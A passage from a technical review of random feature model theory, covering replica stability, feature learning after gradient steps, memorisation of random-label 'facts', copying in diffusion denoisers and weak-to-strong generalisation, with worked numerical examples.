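(n/p)⟨(∂h/∂ω)²⟩ · (1/p) Σ [e_i/(λ + V̂e_i)]² < 1.

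The left-hand side also determines the stability of a message-passing algorithm that repeatedly updates the predictions and the weights from each other. If each prediction starts with a small random error, one round multiplies the variance of these errors by the left-hand side. *Equivalence between algorithmic instability and transition to replica symmetry breaking* (2021) connects the algorithm's instability to replica symmetry breaking for perceptrons.

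Every convex loss passes this test when λ is positive. The slope −∂h/∂ω = ℓ″/(1 + Vℓ″) then lies between 0 and 1/V, so its mean square is at most its mean divided by V. The mean is (p/n)V̂, and inserting it bounds the left-hand side by

(1/V)(1/p) Σ V̂e_i²/(λ + V̂e_i)².

This is less than one because V = (1/p) Σ e_i/(λ + V̂e_i).

The loss that counts wrong signs makes the replica-symmetric solution unstable whenever the best student still makes training errors. For a label of +1 and a prediction ω < 0, the one-dimensional problem moves the output to zero if the penalty for moving it, ω²/(2V), is less than 1, the loss for an error. Otherwise it leaves the output at ω. The size of the shift therefore jumps at ω = −√(2V), and the solution is unstable because the mean square of the shift's slope is infinite.

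A symmetric saddle point can pass the second test, stability against small changes, and still be wrong. This happens in the random energy model, where the overlap jumps from zero to one, and it can be detected only from the entropy.

### Overparameterised students with binary weights

In *Learning through atypical "phase transitions" in overparameterized neural networks*, Baldassi, Lauditi and colleagues (2021) studied a random feature classifier with sign features and output weights restricted to ±1. The teacher's weights are also binary, and the loss is the number of training errors. They used the symmetric ansatz to compute the entropy of the weight vectors that fit every label, and placed the interpolation threshold where this entropy reaches zero.

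With n/d = 2, the threshold is n/p ≈ 1.045, so for d = 1,000 and n = 2,000, perfect students exist once p reaches about 1,914. Typical ones are isolated, with no other perfect student within a small distance. This resembles the random energy model, where two copies are either identical or far apart.

A second transition occurs at n/p ≈ 0.906, or about p = 2,208 in the example. Above this p, some perfect students lie in wide regions that contain many others. These students are exponentially rarer than the isolated ones, but they are the ones practical algorithms find. Baldassi and colleagues ran four algorithms with d = 201 and n/d = 3, and none found a perfect student before the second transition.

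The two kinds of student also have different test errors. Simulated annealing, which samples students according to the Gibbs measure, found isolated solutions in small problems, and their error matched the replica prediction for typical students. In larger problems it stopped finding solutions. The three algorithms that don't sample from the Gibbs measure reached clearly lower errors at large widths. So the replica formula can be right about typical perfect students and still mispredict the error of a trained one. This cannot happen with a convex loss and a positive λ, because there is only one minimiser.

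The location of the second transition is less certain than that of the first. Baldassi and colleagues estimated it from the region around the solutions with the largest margin, and they expect this to slightly underestimate the value of n/p at which it occurs.

One can look for the same problem in a network with continuous weights by training it twice from different starting points and comparing the weights. In a convex model, the set of weights that fit the training data perfectly shrinks to a single point at the interpolation threshold, so the cosine similarity between two solutions should approach one. Baldassi and colleagues tested a committee of nine sign units with n = 10,005 and d = 2,001. Training failed with fewer than about 3,600 weights, and the similarity at that threshold was still well below one. They found the same in a network with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, after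 matching up the interchangeable hidden units of the two solutions.

### Inputs that come in clusters

In a Gaussian mixture, each class of inputs has its own mean and covariance. The student's output is then Gaussian within each class, but not overall. Székely, Bardone and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from higher-order correlations, efficiently*, predicted the error of random feature students on such data with the replica equations for Gaussian mixtures, which give each class k its own mean output m_k, variance q_k and response V_k. With class frequencies ρ_k, an intercept b and the Gaussian distribution function Φ, the misclassification rate is

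E = ρ₊Φ(−(m₊ + b)/√q₊) + ρ₋Φ((m₋ + b)/√q₋).

The one-dimensional problem for η also splits in two. Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

b = [Σ (ρ_k/V_k)⟨η_k − m_k⟩]/[Σ ρ_k/V_k].

The paper prints this equation without the 1/V_k in the numerator.

In their first task, both classes have mean zero. The inputs of one class have variance 1 in every direction, and those of the other have variance 6 along one hidden direction. A classifier that knew this direction would misclassify about 30% of inputs. With n and p proportional to d, the random feature student's error rises to 50% as d grows, because the labels are uncorrelated with every input coordinate and the best linear fit is therefore zero. The replica curve matches the simulations. Trained two-layer networks of the same width learn the task from a number of examples proportional to d, and some of their neurons align with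 the hidden direction.

With n of order d², random features begin to learn, but they still do worse than the networks, and the Gaussian theory no longer matches the simulations. Székely and colleagues suspect that the theory fails because the hidden direction dominates the covariance of the features and also carries information about the label, much like the failure Wen and colleagues analysed at quadratic scaling. Clustering alone does not cause the mismatch, since the theory matches the simulations at both scales when the classes differ only in their means.

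The second task removes the difference in variance, so the classes have the same mean and covariance and differ only in their fourth and higher moments. Random features then stay at chance even with n of order d², a scale at which trained networks learn the task. Comparing the class means and covariances is therefore a useful check before applying the formulas. If the means agree, the proportional theory predicts chance performance.

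### Heavy-tailed inputs

Gaussian equivalence also assumes that no single input entry has much influence. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Empirical Risk Minimization on Entry-wise I.I.D. Heavy-Tailed Data*, dropped this assumption for linear regression without a random feature layer. Their input entries are independent and have infinite variance, because the probability that an entry exceeds x falls like x^(−α), with a tail index α between 0 and 2.

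With Gaussian inputs, the effective problem has the same stiffness and the same random-force variance for every coefficient, set by V̂ and q̂ in the saddle-point equations. With heavy-tailed inputs, one extreme entry can largely determine the coefficient it multiplies. The variance of the force then differs between coefficients, and a random convex function replaces the stiffness. The saddle-point equations determine the whole distribution of these functions instead of a few scalars. Takanami and colleagues found that the predicted distribution of coefficient errors matched simulations at d = 4,096.

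For large n/d, the typical prediction error, excluding label noise, falls like (n/d)^(−1/α), compared with (n/d)^(−1/2) for Gaussian inputs. With α = 1, ten times as much data reduces the typical error tenfold instead of about threefold. But the probability of an error above any fixed size falls only like d/n, whereas for Gaussian inputs it falls exponentially. Both heavy-tailed rates follow because the prediction error has the same distribution as the inputs, multiplied by a scale of order (n/d)^(−1/α), and the probability of exceeding a fixed size is proportional to the α-th power of that scale.

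The mean squared test error is infinite here, so one needs a loss that grows more slowly, such as the absolute error when α is above 1. A mean squared error that keeps jumping as the test set grows is a sign of heavy tails. The numerical law may not apply to a random feature student, because the activation function changes the tails; sign features, for example, are always ±1.

### What one gradient step does to the features

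In an ordinary network, training changes the first layer too. Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues analysed the first gradient step in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning* (2022). They started with random F and small random output weights w⁰, took one gradient step on F, then froze F and fitted the output weights by ridge regression on fresh data.

The gradient for column f_i is proportional to

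w⁰_i Σ y σ′(f_i·c/√d) c,

summed over the training examples, since the network's initial output is close to zero. The average of σ′ under a Gaussian input is κ1. Replacing σ′ with this average makes every column move along the same vector, the label-weighted mean of the inputs,

β̂ = (1/n) Σ y c.

The rest of σ′ contributes a matrix whose largest singular value is smaller by a factor of about √n, up to logarithms. The update therefore adds approximately the rank-one matrix ηκ1β̂w⁰ᵀ to F/√d, where η is the step size.

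This vector points partly towards the teacher. Let the label be a function of c·θ/√d, and let L be the fraction of its variance that is linear in c·θ/√d. If n₀ examples go into the step, the correlation between β̂ and θ is

γ = √(L/(L + d/n₀)).

For sign labels L = 2/π, so the correlation is 0.62 with n₀ = d and 0.93 with n₀ = 10d.

With a step size η that stays fixed as p grows, the change is detectable only if it stands out from the random weights. Take tanh features, a noiseless linear teacher, n = 4d and p = 2d. The largest singular value of F/√d is initially about 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41. According to the formula of Ba and colleagues, a singular value separates from the rest once η exceeds 1.76. At η = 3 it is 2.76, and its singular vector has a correlation of 0.75 with the teacher.

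For odd activations, Ba and colleagues prove that Gaussian equivalence still holds after any fixed number of such small steps. One step lowers the error of the ridge student for every n/d and p/d, provided that both the teacher and σ have a linear part, but the improvement vanishes as p/d goes to infinity. The student still learns only linear functions of c, so its error before label noise cannot fall below the variance of the teacher's nonlinear part, which is 0.363 for sign labels and 0.027 for a tanh teacher. The usual formulas for random features do not predict this improvement, because F is now partly aligned with θ and the coefficients a_i matter.

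### A large step breaks the linear limit

If η grows like √p, each column moves by an amount comparable to its length. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) derived replica equations for this case in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They approximate the new first layer by a random matrix plus a spike of strength r along a direction v that has correlation γ with θ. If the initial output weights are equal, the argument of every feature contains the same extra term ra, where a = v·c/√d.

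The replacement features for a given a are

K0(a)·1 + K1(a)·Fᵀc/√d + K*(a)·z,

where F now stands for the random part of the weights. The constants κ0, κ1 and κ* have become functions of a. For instance, K0(a) = ⟨σ(g + ra)⟩, averaged over a standard Gaussian g. In the plain model, a student with a nonzero κ0 keeps the sum of its weights near zero. Here that sum multiplies K0(a), which is a nonlinear function of the learned direction, so the student can put it to use. In the other directions it remains linear. The replica computation averages over a last and tracks additional overlaps, including this sum.

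Suppose that the first step used many examples, so that γ = 1. Cui and colleagues then show that, for the best λ, the error is at most the mean squared distance between the teacher and the best multiple of K0(a). For erf features and sign labels, the integrals give

1 − (2/π)·arctan²(r√(2/3))/arcsin(2r²/(3 + 2r²)).

| Spike strength r | Bound on the squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.363 |
| 1 | 0.275 |
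| 2 | 0.185 |
| 3 | 0.134 |
| 5 | 0.086 |

The linear floor in the first row applies to the squared error. A linear student can still predict the signs well, so the misclassification rate may improve less.

One gradient step rarely gives perfect learning. The student can combine only K0(a) and a·K1(a) along the learned direction, and most teachers lie outside their span. An erf teacher with erf features is an exception, because ⟨erf(g + ra)⟩ = erf(ra/√3) equals the teacher at r = √3. Ba and colleagues prove that the error, excluding label noise, then falls at least as fast as d/n, up to a constant. When γ = 1, the formula for r gives r = √3 at η/d = √3(p/d)/κ1², whereas Cui and colleagues print √(3p/d)/κ1.

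Cui and colleagues compared the equations with networks trained using the actual gradient step, with d = 2,000 and tanh features. The predicted and measured errors agreed closely for a tanh teacher and a sine teacher. The spiked matrix is an approximation because it ignores some correlations that the step creates between the weights. The replica derivation has also not been proved.

Step sizes between these two extremes let the student fit a polynomial of limited degree along v. In the expansion of σ, the k-th power of the shift adds a vector of length about √p(η/√p)^k to the features. This vector stands out from the noise once η reaches p^((k−1)/(2k)), which is p^(1/4) for the quadratic term and p^(1/3) for the cubic term.

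### A second step on the same data

With n proportional to d, a single step finds only one direction, and only if the teacher has a linear part. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out what a second step adds. With step sizes of order p^s₁ and p^s₂, both exponents below ½, it can add further directions. Their number is s₂/(½ − s₁), rounded down, as long as σ has enough nonlinear terms. The k-th direction is

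(1/n) Σ y ŷ₁^k c,

where ŷ₁ = β̂·c is the prediction from the first step.

What the second step learns depends on whether it uses fresh data. Take a purely cubic teacher, y = He₃(a), with a the coordinate along θ. It has no linear part, so β̂ is uninformative, and a second step on fresh examples learns nothing about θ either. If the second step reuses the same examples, ŷ₁ contains (d/n)y, because each example contributed its own label to β̂. The direction with k = 2 therefore contains the average of (d/n)²y³c. The cubed label has a linear part, since ⟨a·He₃(a)³⟩ ≈ 22, so the weights align with the teacher.

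Moniri and Hassani confirmed this in simulations with n = 40,000, d = 14,000 and p = 20,000. With the exponents 0.3 and 0.4, the formula gives two added directions. The second singular vector of the trained weights aligned with the teacher when the data were reused but not when they were fresh. These results describe the weights, so a formula for the test error after two steps would need a further calculation.

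### Applying the results to real networks

The random feature formulas describe a network whose first-layer weights have barely changed during training. For a network that learns features, they can give the wrong error, required sample size and best width, and the ridge penalty they identify as optimal need not be optimal. The formulas are usually too pessimistic. Székely and colleagues trained networks to distinguish artificial images from Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance, at d = 20. The network closest to a random feature model failed with 20,000 examples, while networks free to change their features learned the task from far fewer.

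Real images contain much of this information. Székely and colleagues cite an experiment in which keeping only the mean and covariance of each class in the CIFAR10 training images cut the accuracy of deep networks by up to 65 percentage points.

The covariance equations of Loureiro and colleagues still apply if one freezes the earlier layers after training and refits the last layer on fresh data with the squared loss.

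Before applying the random feature formulas to a trained network, one can compare the singular values of its first layer with those at initialisation. Isolated large values mean that the layer has learned particular directions, though small changes can remain hidden among the random weights. With Gaussian inputs and n proportional to d, one can also compare the network's squared error, after subtracting the label noise, with that of the best linear function of the inputs. If the network's error is lower, it must have learned features.

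## Putting new questions to the same method: memorised facts, generative models and weak supervision

The saddle-point equations determine both the test error and how much the student's output on a training example changes when that example is included in training. They also hold for many kinds of label. Theorists can therefore use the same random feature model to study other learning tasks and measure other quantities. Recent papers have used it to study whether one model can both learn a rule and memorise its exceptions, when an image generator starts to copy its training data, and whether a model can outperform the one that labelled its training set.

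### Rules and facts in one training set

English speakers learn a rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and memorise "went" as an exception. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues puts both kinds of item in one training set. With probability 1 − ε, an input gets the teacher's label, sign(c·θ/√d). Otherwise it gets a random label of ±1, a "fact" that no rule predicts. The student's training data doesn't mark which labels are facts.

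The test error is the error rate on new inputs with the teacher's labels. The recall error is the fraction of facts that the trained student gets wrong when given the same inputs again. In training, the facts act as ordinary label noise that flips a label with probability ε/2. The only difference from the usual noisy-label problem is that the student is also scored on whether it memorises the facts.

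The test error is still arccos(M/√Q)/π. For the recall error, Farné and colleagues use the device by which Hu and Lu obtained the average of ŷ². They add τ·n times the recall error to the training objective and differentiate its minimum, divided by n, at τ = 0. In the replica formula, the output term splits into one part for rule examples and one for facts, and the extra cost enters only the part for facts. The overlaps also shift with τ, but the formula is stationary in them, so their shift has no first-order effect. The result is

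recall error = probability that y·η(y, ω) < 0,

where y is a fair coin flip and ω an independent Gaussian of variance Q. As before, ω and η are the student's outputs on the example before and after training includes it. For the squared loss, η = (ω + Vy)/(1 + V), so the student misremembers a fact only if ω has the wrong sign and is larger than V in size:

recall error = Φ(−V/√Q),

with Φ the Gaussian distribution function. The formula is the same for the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ). A larger V therefore makes memorising easier.

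The calculation also covers activation functions with κ0 ≠ 0, which Gerace and colleagues had excluded for simplicity. These functions add one unknown, the student's mean output. Because the labels +1 and −1 are symmetric, there is a solution in which this mean is zero.

### Equal test error, unequal recall

For the squared loss, one can again split the label into a part that is linear in the teacher's signal and an uncorrelated remainder. The linear part now has the coefficient (1 − ε)√(2/π), and the problem becomes ridge regression with label noise

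Δ = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1.

Since a very wide student does best when its total penalty a = b + λ/κ1² equals Δ, all activation functions with b ≤ Δ reach the same test error with the right λ. Their recall differs, because

V = (n/d)(1 − M)/(M(a − b)) − 1.

At a fixed total penalty, M and Q are the same for every activation function, but V grows as b approaches a. The nonlinear part of the features regularises the linear rule as strongly as an explicit penalty does, but it also lets the student fit individual labels, which an explicit penalty limits.

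With ε = 0.1 and n/d ≈ 2.22, one of the settings that Farné and colleagues plot, the formulas give these error rates for very wide students:

| Activation | b | Test error, best λ | Recall error, best λ | Test error, λ → 0 | Recall error, λ → 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 0 | 0.208 | 0.244 | 0.229 | 0.196 |
| erf | 0.095 | 0.208 | 0.167 | 0.221 | 0 |
| ReLU | 0.363 | 0.208 | 0.013 | 0.212 | 0 |
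| sign | 0.571 | 0.208 | below 0.0001 | 0.210 | 0 |
| any with b = Δ | 0.939 | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 | 0 |

No method can have a test error below 0.201 in this setting. Even without a penalty, the linear student fails to memorise about a fifth of the facts, since it has only d weights for 2.22d labels. Every nonlinear student can memorise all of them, but only one with b = Δ does so without increasing its test error. The ideal b depends on the fraction of facts but not on the amount of data. For example, a Gaussian kernel exp(−s(1 − c·c′/d)) has b = (eˢ − 1 − s)/s, which reaches the ideal value at s ≈ 1.2 for ε = 0.1 and at s ≈ 1.6 for ε = 0.2.

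Simulations at d = 3,000 with n = 2d confirmed the predicted trade-off between the two errors for a Gaussian kernel. A quadratic kernel with the same κ1 and κ* gave the same curve, as expected if only these two constants matter.

At finite width, the squared loss allows perfect recall once p reaches n, but the test error is high near this threshold. With sign features, λ → 0 and the same data, a student with p = n/2 has a test error of 0.380 and a recall error of 0.159. At p = 2n, recall is perfect and the test error is 0.331. The test error falls to 0.238 at p = 10n and to 0.210 in the kernel limit. Extra width thus lets the student memorise the facts and still learn the rule. Farné and colleagues also varied λ at each width and found that, as p/d grew, both errors could be reduced together and quickly approached the kernel limit.

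### The hinge loss and the speed of learning

The hinge loss requires only the correct sign with a margin, so the student needs fewer weights to store the facts. A linear student with the squared loss recalls all facts only up to n = d, whatever ε is. With the hinge loss, the limit is n = 2d if all labels are random (Cover's result) and about 3.8d for ε = 0.1.

With the hinge loss, unlike the squared loss, the activation function affects the test error even at the best λ, because the hinge loss depends on more than variances. In the setting of the table, the lowest test errors are 0.2094 for the linear student, 0.2068 for erf and 0.2031 for ReLU. These are close to the theoretical minimum, but reaching them requires a positive λ. Farné and colleagues found no kernel that combines the lowest possible hinge-loss test error with perfect recall. If perfect recall is required, the two losses give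 nearly the same test error and ideal b.

For large n/d, the test error with the squared loss falls like (n/d)^(−1/2), with a coefficient that depends on ε but not on λ or the kernel. Memorising facts therefore doesn't slow learning of the rule, at least to leading order. The best possible method's error falls faster, like d/n. Numerical solutions suggest that the hinge loss also has the slower rate whenever there are facts to memorise. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any neural network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts.

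### Random labels on photographs of cars

To test the theory on real images, Farné and colleagues built a dataset from CIFAR10. The rule is that cats have the label +1 and dogs −1, and the facts are cars with random labels. Kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, n = 4d (12,288 images) and ε = 0.2 showed the same kind of trade-off as the theory. The test error was lowest at a kernel parameter of s ≈ 6.75 when λ was near 0, and at s ≈ 4 with the best λ.

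The numerical results do not agree with the theory. For Gaussian inputs, the theory predicts that s ≈ 1.6 is ideal and that every smaller s does equally well after tuning λ. Gaussian and quadratic kernels with equal κ1 and κ* also gave different curves on the images. Natural images have directions of very different variance, so κ1 and κ* alone can't summarise a kernel.

Farné and colleagues also tested learned features. They trained a two-layer and a four-layer convolutional network of about the same size on 6,144 images, of which 1,228 were randomly labelled cars (the facts). They then froze everything except the output weights and refitted those by ridge regression for every λ. With random, untrained features, the student failed to memorise a substantial fraction of the facts at the λ with the lowest test error. The trained two-layer network had a lower test error and better recall, but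 some of the trade-off between them remained. The trade-off disappeared in the four-layer network, where the refitted weights with the lowest test error still matched the random labels of all 1,228 cars.

The theory's ideal kernel behaves this way, but the experiment cannot show how training produces such features. It also does not show that depth is the cause, since the networks differ in other ways too.

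### When a denoiser copies its training data

Diffusion models generate images by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. During training, the network learns to predict the noise added to each image. If it learns to denoise the n training images perfectly, the model always generates one of them, so memorisation is a fault in these models.

To turn this into a random feature problem, mix a training point c_i with fresh Gaussian noise ξ,

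c = √(1 − δ)·c_i + √δ·ξ,

where δ between 0 and 1 is the noise level, and let the student predict the d components of ξ from the features σ(Fᵀc/√d). This amounts to d regressions that share the same features, and the noise takes the place of the labels. If the data are standard Gaussian, the best prediction is the linear rule √δ·c, which acts as the teacher. A student that memorises instead predicts the displacement from the nearest training point.

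George, Veiga and Macris (2025) solved this model in the proportional limit in *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features*. They used Gaussian equivalence and linear pencils rather than replicas. Linear pencils are a random matrix technique that builds a large block matrix whose inverse contains the required products. Their analysis includes a new parameter, the number m of noise draws for each training point.

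With m = 1, the problem resembles ordinary regression, and the test error peaks at p = n and falls again beyond it. With m = ∞ and low noise, the test error is small for p well below n, rises steeply near p = n and stays high, while the training error becomes small. In this case the student is trained on the whole cloud of noisy points around each training point, and with p above n it has enough features to represent a field that points back to the centre of each cloud. More noise draws therefore lower the test error when p < n and raise it when p > n. At low noise levels, the test error with m = 1 is at least a hundred times smaller than with m = ∞.

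In simulations with Gaussian data, George and colleagues started the generation process from slightly noisy versions of training points and checked whether it ended at a training point. With m = 50, it often did for n < p and never did for n > p. The test shows that trajectories near a training point get trapped, but not how often a trajectory from pure noise would get that close. Convolutional networks trained on Fashion-MNIST copied more when n was small relative to p, and overparameterised ones copied more when m was large.

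### Copying begins later with more data

The results for m = ∞ describe a student trained to the end. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, asked when copying begins during training. Gradient descent on the output weights fits each eigenvector of the p × p feature covariance U, averaged over the noise, in a time proportional to

(p/d)/(δ × its eigenvalue).

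The only new part is therefore the eigenvalue distribution, which Bonnaire and colleagues derived with the replica method. The method applies because −½ log det(U − zI) is the logarithm of a Gaussian integral, and its derivative in z gives the trace that determines the eigenvalue distribution. They obtained two coupled equations for data of any variance, whereas the random matrix calculation of George and colleagues gives four equations for data of unit variance.

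The nonlinear strength κ*² now splits into two parts. Two noisy copies of the same training point share a part v², and the remaining part s² differs between copies. For p much larger than n and n much larger than d, the eigenvalues form three groups:

| Number of eigenvalues | Size | Effect of fitting them |
|---|---|---|
| d | of order p/d | the student learns the linear rule |
| n | about s² + v²p/n | the student memorises the training points |
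| p − n − d | s² | none on training or test loss |

The student learns the rule in a time that doesn't depend on n. When p/n is large enough for v²p/n to dominate s², inserting the middle eigenvalue gives a memorisation time of about n/(dδv²), which is proportional to n. More data therefore lengthens the period after the student has learned the rule and before it starts to memorise the training data. The student can still end up memorising if training continues, so stopping early serves the same purpose as a ridge penalty. In simulations at d = 100 and p = 64d, the training and test losses separated at times proportional to the predicted memorisation time.

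Bonnaire and colleagues found the same two times in a standard image network with 4 million weights, trained on 128 to 32,768 small grey-scale photographs of faces. The generated images stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of photographs n. The network began copying training photographs after about 300n steps, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,000 photographs. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

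The onset of copying remained proportional to n even when every update used the whole training set, so that all networks had seen each image equally often. The number of noise draws per image therefore cannot fully explain why smaller training sets lead to earlier copying. The experiments used stochastic gradient descent, whereas most practitioners train with Adam. On artificial data, Adam also produced two separate times, but after far fewer steps.

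### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Burns and colleagues reported in 2024 that a strong model trained only on a weaker model's predictions can make fewer errors than the weaker model. In 2025, Medvedev and colleagues extended this to random feature models that differ only in width. The weak model has p features and is trained on the true labels with unlimited data, so its only error comes from its limited width. The strong model is infinitely wide and is trained only on the weak model's outputs, using gradient descent that starts from zero weights and stops at time t.

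Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derived formulas for both errors. The weak model's error depends on the quantities that describe an unpenalised student with p below n. If the target has variance one and mode k of the kernel contains a share ρ_k of it, then

weak error = Σ ρ_k(1 − L_k),

where the learnabilities L_k = Λ_k/(Λ_k + g) sum to p. The strong model fits mode k up to a fraction f_k = 1 − e^(−Λ_k t), and

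strong error = Σ ρ_k(1 − L_k f_k)² + R·Σ ρ_k L_k(1 − L_k),

with R = Σ L_k(1 − L_k)f_k² / Σ L_k(1 − L_k).

The first term is a squared bias, and the second is the variance from the weak model's random choice of features. As t → ∞, all f_k and R tend to one, so the two terms add up to the weak model's error and the strong model matches the weak model. At intermediate times, the strong model's error can be lower. The weak model's random errors lie mostly in the many modes with tiny eigenvalues, which take a long time to learn. If the target lies in modes with larger eigenvalues, the strong model can learn it before fitting those errors, and training can be stopped at that point.

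For a linear target and a weak model with p = 2d sign features, L = 0.696 for every linear mode and the weak error is 0.304. A strong model that has learned only the linear modes has R ≈ 0.14 and an error of 0.122.

The formula also limits how much the strong model can improve on the weak one. Dropping the variance and setting f_k = 1 leaves Σ ρ_k(1 − L_k)², which is at least the square of the weak error. In the example this bound is 0.093. Medvedev and colleagues had proved the corresponding bound for the actual strong model, and Oliveira and Paquette show that the strong model can reach this order of improvement. They take ReLU features, inputs on a sphere and a target of a single polynomial degree ℓ that appears in the ReLU's expansion, and let p grow like d^α with α > ℓ. The weak error is then of order d^(−(α−ℓ)), and with the right stopping time the strong error is of the order of the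 weak error squared. For d = 100, a quadratic target and 100,000 features, the weak error is of order 0.1 and the strong error of order 0.01. If α is below ℓ, the weak model learns almost nothing, so the strong model has nothing to improve on.

When the target mixes several degrees, the gain can be less than quadratic, because a stopping time that suits one degree may be wrong for another.

The derivation uses random matrix theory instead of replicas. The strong model's error contains the inverse of the weak model's random feature matrix twice, so computing it requires a deterministic equivalent for a product of two inverses. Oliveira and Paquette derive this equivalent for Gaussian features and assume, without proof, that ReLU features have the same limit. Their simulations of gradient descent closely match the formulas.

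Ildiz and colleagues had already studied the related problem of ridge regression on another model's predictions in 2025, working in the proportional limit, and determined when the second model improves on the first. All these results are comparisons with the weak model. In the setting of Oliveira and Paquette, an infinitely wide model trained to the end on unlimited true labels would have no error on any target that its kernel can represent. Weak supervision is useful when such labels are not available.
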